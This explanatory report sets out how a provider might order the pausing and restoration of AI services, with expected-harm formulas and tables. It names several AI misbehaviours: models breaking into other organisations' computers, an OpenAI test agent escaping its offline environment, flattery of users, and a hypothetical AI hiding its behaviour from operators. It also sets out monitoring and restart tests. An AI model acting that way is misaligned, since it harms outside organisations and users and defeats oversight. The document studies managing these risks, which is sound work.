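No AI provider appears to have published a recovery order for the different uses of its models. The closest example is a list that Sam Altman of OpenAI posted in August 2025, when the launch of GPT-5 left the company short of computing capacity. The Stack reports that paying ChatGPT users came first, followed by existing commitments to API customers, then the free version of ChatGPT, then new API demand. The list was for allocating capacity, not for recovering from an outage. It was also based on what OpenAI had sold, so a hospital and a games company that both used the API would have had the same priority.

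The US government restores telephone and data lines in a different order. Under a scheme described by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the organisations eligible for priority are typically first responders, health care providers, emergency call centres and public utilities. A similar scheme for AI would favour clinical triage and cyber defence over chat, even if chat had more subscribers.

*Disaster Recovery for AI Infrastructure*, a blog post by Introl, which sells data-centre services, recommends an RTO of 15 minutes for models that answer users. For training, it recommends an RTO of four to eight hours and an RPO of two to four hours. These targets depend on the type of computing, so a companion chatbot would get the same 15-minute RTO as a triage model. The invented provider's four-hour RPO for research agents is at the upper end of Introl's RPO range for training.

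Hospitals and government departments rank systems by use, as a business impact analysis (BIA) does. *Explaining Impact Tiers*, from the University of California, San Francisco, allows up to 15 minutes to restore core technology and up to six hours for systems that doctors need for immediate decisions. The invented provider also puts shared infrastructure before clinical tools, but its one-hour target for monitoring is four times the university's limit for core technology. In the UK, the Ministry of Justice's *Service Levels for MoJ Applications* has five levels, the highest for applications whose loss causes immediate harm. These should return within minutes and lose almost no data.

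*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao et al., 2026) ranks the tasks people use Claude for, based on 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. An AI model rated each task from 0 to 3 according to how hard a mistake would be to reverse, who would see it and how much damage it could do.

| Kind of conversation | Average criticality |
|---|---|
| Legal and financial guidance | 2.14 |
| Business support | 1.75 |
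| Career support | 1.70 |
| Software development | 1.37 |
| Personal health and lifestyle | 1.19 |
| Academic coursework | 1.06 |

This scale measures the harm from a wrong answer, but the recovery order depends on the harm from a late one. Someone drafting a contract can often wait until tomorrow but needs the draft to be right. The scores are therefore more useful for deciding which services to pause than which to restore first. They also exclude Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the agents that can do the most damage.

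### Deciding whether to pause a service

Now suppose that the hardware is fine, but staff discover that the provider's models sometimes break into other organisations' computers to finish a task. Let h be the expected hourly harm from leaving a service running, which is the probability of serious harm in an hour multiplied by its cost. The provider should pause the service when

h > L(1 − f)

American courts use similar reasoning when they decide whether to issue an order forbidding something before a trial. Eslamimehr cites a ruling under which a judge grants the order if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the chance that the plaintiff is right, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the order is refused, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if it is granted.

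Coding agents save their users $30,000 an hour compared with the fallback. If they have a 1-in-1,000 chance each hour of causing $100 million of harm, the expected harm per hour, h, is $100,000, so the provider should pause them. If the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, h is $10,000 and the provider may restore them. Expected harm equals the savings at a chance of about 1 in 3,300.

The next table applies the rule to every service. If staff can stop only one service at a time, and each takes equally long to stop, they should start with the one whose h exceeds its net loss by the most.

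| Order | Service | Hourly chance and size of harm | h | Net loss from pausing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider's research agents | 1 in 200, $100 million | $500,000 | $40,000 | Pause |
| 2 | Coding agents | 1 in 1,000, $100 million | $100,000 | $30,000 | Pause |
| 3 | Cyber-defence access | 1 in 5,000, $500 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | Pause |
| 4 | Consumer and companion chat | 1 in 1,000, $10 million | $10,000 | $20,000 | Keep running |
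| 5 | Customer service | 1 in 1,000, $10 million | $10,000 | $40,000 | Keep running |
| 6 | Payment-fraud screening | 1 in 1,000, $10 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | Keep running |
| 7 | Clinical triage | 1 in 1,000, $10 million | $10,000 | $200,000 | Keep running |
| 8 | Safety monitoring | Stopping it would add to the danger | – | – | Stop last, if at all |

If the provider reversed its restoration order, it would pause research agents first and chat second. Chat moves down to fourth place because this provider's chat model has no tools, so it has few ways to break into anything. Coding agents and cyber-defence access each move up one place. Coding agents can run programs and often hold their users' passwords. The cyber-defence model is the best at breaking into computers and has fewer safeguards than the public version.

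For the other five services, the pause order is the reverse of the restoration order. Research agents are restored last and paused first because they have the weakest safeguards and nobody outside the company needs them this week. Triage, fraud screening and customer service are disruptive to stop, and in this example they only return answers or scores. Monitoring is restored first and paused last because staff need it whenever anything else is running.

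In June 2026, by contrast, cyber defenders regained access to Mythos 5 before the public regained access to Fable 5. At the time, officials feared that customers would misuse the models. In this example the danger comes from the model itself, so vetting its users would not help.

OpenAI has followed part of this order in practice. After the July break-ins, it delayed its research runs and kept its products available. The commentary *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* describes another case, in which the company withdrew a model even from its own staff until it could reduce the problem.

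A different fault would produce a different order. Suppose the models start flattering people, as GPT-4o did, and this harms five users an hour, with the provider valuing the harm to each at $20,000. For chat, h rises to $100,000, five times the net loss from pausing it, while the danger from coding agents barely changes. The provider should then pause chat first or return it to an earlier version. It needs a separate pause order for each main type of fault.

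### Restoring part of a service

A provider can usually run a service in a reduced form instead of stopping it. The next table compares four ways of running the coding agents while the fault remains.

| Mode | Loss avoided per hour | Expected harm per hour | Net benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | $30,000 | $100,000 | −$70,000 |
| No internet access | $24,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
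| Suggestions that a programmer applies | $18,000 | $1,000 | $17,000 |
| Stopped | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Cutting off the agents' internet access keeps most of their value, but they could still damage the systems they work on. Limiting them to suggestions is the best choice here, even though it prevents only 60% of the loss they normally prevent. This depends on programmers reading the suggestions before applying them. If programmers accept everything without reading it, the expected harm may return to nearly its original level while the provider believes it has restored a safe version.

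Staff can use the same comparison to restore a service in stages, starting with suggestions, then agents without internet access, and finally full access. At each stage, they check that the expected harm is below the loss avoided. Each move to a new stage should also avoid more additional loss than it adds in expected harm. In the table, moving from suggestions to agents without internet access would avoid another $6,000 of loss an hour but add $19,000 of expected harm, so staff should wait until they have reduced the danger further.

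### When the restart condition takes longer than the MTD

The restart condition for full access might be an hourly chance of serious harm below 1 in 10,000. Proving this directly would take more than three years, which is far too long. If n hours of testing pass without serious harm, one can be about 95% confident that the hourly chance is below 3/n, so reaching 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 hours of running at full scale without serious harm.

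Staff can instead count something more common than a disaster, such as attempts to break out of a test environment. If they assume that one attempt in 100 would lead to serious harm, they must show that attempts occur less than once every 100 hours. This takes about 300 hours of testing without an attempt, or fewer if they run more agents in the tests than customers normally use. The result depends on the assumed 1 in 100, which staff cannot check without letting some attempts succeed.

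Even 300 hours is ten times the coding agents' MTD of 30 hours. A pause that long would cost $9 million, ten times the loss that managers called unacceptable, but running the unrepaired agents for the same 300 hours would cause an expected $30 million of harm. Passing the MTD does not make the agents safer, so it is not a reason to restart them.

The MTD is still useful as a deadline for finding another way to deliver the service. To stay within B for 300 hours, a fallback would have to prevent 98% of the loss instead of 80%. Offering suggestions from the start would cut the net loss to $12,000 an hour and extend the MTD to 75 hours. That gives customers three days to move urgent work to another provider or to an earlier model without the fault. If customers cannot do either, senior managers have to accept a loss above B and decide who will pay for it.

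A long pause can also make the comparison misleading. Suppose that after four days customers begin to cancel projects, and the net loss from pausing rises from $30,000 to $120,000 an hour, which now exceeds h. Under the formula, the agents should be restarted, even though they are as dangerous as before. A limit on the probability of catastrophe, set before the pause, would prevent this.

Some safe pauses take longer than the time available. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development that have to keep risk under a ceiling and end before a developer's lead runs out. In one example, safety research would need 35.5 months to bring the risk down, but the lead allows only 12. A provider can do a similar check in advance by comparing how long its tests will likely take with each service's MTD. If the tests always take longer than the MTD, faster repairs will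 not help, and the provider has to improve the fallback or find a quicker test.

The wait also depends on whether the fault was accidental. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control, because people can reset them quickly once the systems have stopped triggering each other. If an AI is working against its operators, they have to remove the threat before restarting the service. An estimated restart time is therefore much more reliable for a software fault than for a model that may be hiding its behaviour.

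OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows how hard it is to write a restart condition. An agent in a test environment without internet access had found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company stopped all use of its most capable models. OpenAI promised to resume training only after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Engineers can test whether a known gap is closed, but the promise of more red-teaming doesn't specify what result it must achieve. A limit on the number and severity of problems that testers may still find would make that condition clearer.

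Condon reports that OpenAI also expects to have to "hit pause" again. Four pauses of 20 hours in a year would each be within the coding agents' MTD but would together cost $2.4 million, well over twice B, so customers need a yearly limit as well as a limit for each pause.

### Whose losses count

So far L has combined everyone's losses. The next table divides the same net losses by who bears them, in thousands of dollars an hour. It omits monitoring because monitoring's loss is the sum of the other services' losses.

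| Service | Provider | Customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical triage | 4 | 46 | 150 |
| Payment-fraud screening | 6 | 74 | 20 |
| Cyber-defence access | 2 | 20 | 28 |
| Customer service | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| The provider's research agents | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding agents | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Consumer and companion chat | 15 | 4 | 1 |

If each group sets one loss limit for all the services, its restoration order depends only on these hourly losses. The provider would restore its research agents first, then chat and coding agents, and finally triage and cyber-defence access, which matter least to its income. Customers would start with fraud screening. The public would start with triage, followed by cyber-defence access.

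The provider need not have bad intentions to rank services in this order. A hospital may pay very little for a triage model relative to the harm a delay causes its patients, and the provider's accounts record only the payment. Contracts can narrow the difference. If the provider owed hospitals $50,000 for every hour that triage was down, triage would move from sixth place in its order to first.

The difference is larger for harm from running a service, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose the coding agents have a 1-in-100,000 chance each hour of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 an hour, more than three times the $30,000 that a pause costs everyone together. But if the provider is worth $1 billion, its own expected loss is at most $10,000 an hour, less than the $12,000 it would lose by pausing. A provider that considered only its own money would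 keep the agents running, which is the best argument for letting somebody outside the company order a pause.

### What money leaves out

Averages hide how often a catastrophe would happen. At a 1-in-10,000 chance each hour, the money test lets the coding agents return, because they avoid $30,000 of loss and cause $10,000 of expected harm. If they ran all year at that level of risk, the chance of at least one $100 million disaster would be

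1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁸⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 58%

Few boards would accept those odds, and the people harmed might not be the ones who benefited. The probability is also uncertain, because too few such disasters have occurred to measure their frequency.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent may act on stored information only if the expected loss is below one limit, the probability of serious harm is below another, and acting is no worse than holding back. A provider could apply the same conditions to a whole service. If it accepted a 1% chance of a disaster in a year, the hourly chance would have to be below about 1 in 870,000. Agents with an hourly chance of 1 in 10,000 would reach the 1% limit in about 100 hours, so the provider could justify restoring them for a short trial but not permanently.

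Money is also a poor measure of what chat is worth to someone in distress. A $20 monthly subscription comes to less than three cents an hour. A provider that values an outage by lost subscriptions gives no more weight to a person who loses a companion chatbot during a crisis at night than to someone who was asleep. Shao and colleagues' low average for personal health has a similar limitation, because a few urgent conversations can be lost among thousands of questions about diet and exercise.

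Keeping the chatbot running may not protect that person either. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four chat models on 17 caregiving scenarios, and even the best model at detecting a crisis missed 55% of the signals. The test was small and the models are now old, so the figure may not apply to current products. Still, it shows why a provider should not assume that a restored chatbot will help someone in crisis.

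The provider can deal with this group separately from the rest of chat. A simple page with helpline numbers needs no AI model and can run on different computers. By the Ministry of Justice's standard, the page would belong in the top level, with a recovery time of minutes, even though chat as a whole ranks seventh. Before a planned pause, the provider could also warn people who use companion chat heavily and let them read their old conversations. It should judge these measures by how many people in distress can reach a human, and how quickly, instead of by revenue.

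### Changing the assumptions tenfold

Large errors in L are realistic. After the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, which lasted 15 to 16 hours, estimates of the insured loss ranged from $38 million to $581 million, a fifteenfold difference. Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* also reports that most policies had a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours before cover began. Clinical triage would exceed its four-hour MTD before such a policy paid anything.

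If every L is too high by the same factor, the MTDs change but the order does not. An error in the L of a single service can move that service several places. If fraud screening loses a tenth as much as the provider estimates, its MTD is 100 hours and it falls from third place to seventh. If chat loses ten times as much as estimated, its MTD is 4.8 hours and it rises from seventh to third. If triage loses ten times as much, its MTD is 24 minutes. Triage needs an hour of checks after a restart, so no repair could be fast enough, and the hospitals would need a better fallback.

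The share of the loss that the fallback prevents affects the MTD most when that share is high. If the banks' old rules prevented 95% of the loss instead of 50%, the MTD for fraud screening would rise tenfold, to 100 hours. If they prevented nothing, the MTD would only halve, to five hours. A provider should therefore be most skeptical when a customer reports an almost perfect fallback but has never rehearsed it.

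Suppose that each service's L could be wrong by up to ten times in either direction, with errors that are independent and equally likely at every proportion in that range. The chance that the table has a given pair in the right order is then:

| Pair | MTDs in the ranking | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-defence access before coding agents | 24 and 30 hours | 55% |
| Clinical triage before fraud screening | 4 and 10 hours | 68% |
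| Clinical triage before research agents | 4 and 168 hours | 98% |

The top and bottom of the ranking are reliable, but the order of adjacent services is little better than a guess. Monitoring stays first whatever its estimated loss, because the other services depend on it. A provider could reasonably sort its services into a few broad tiers, as UCSF and the Ministry of Justice do, so that it doesn't have to decide whether cyber defence should be fifth or sixth.

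Errors in h are also least likely to change the pause decisions for services at either end of the ranking. If h is ten times too high, the research agents should still stop, because $50,000 exceeds their net loss of $40,000, but coding agents and cyber-defence access should keep running. If h is ten times too low, triage should still run, but chat and customer service should stop, and fraud screening exactly breaks even. Better estimates of h are therefore most useful for the services in the middle. For the research agents, staff can order the pause first and refine the numbers later.

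Some of the uncertainty comes from the categories. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists 52 possible uses of agents in finance alone, each of which varies with the customers, the data, the consequences of failure and the country. It separates sorting fraud alerts from blocking fraudulent payments as they happen. Sorting might wait until the next day, but blocking is useful only before the money leaves. The invented provider ranks both as fraud screening and allows eight hours for each, which is too slow for blocking and unnecessarily fast for sorting. The provider could ask each bank how it uses the model and give the two uses separate deadlines.
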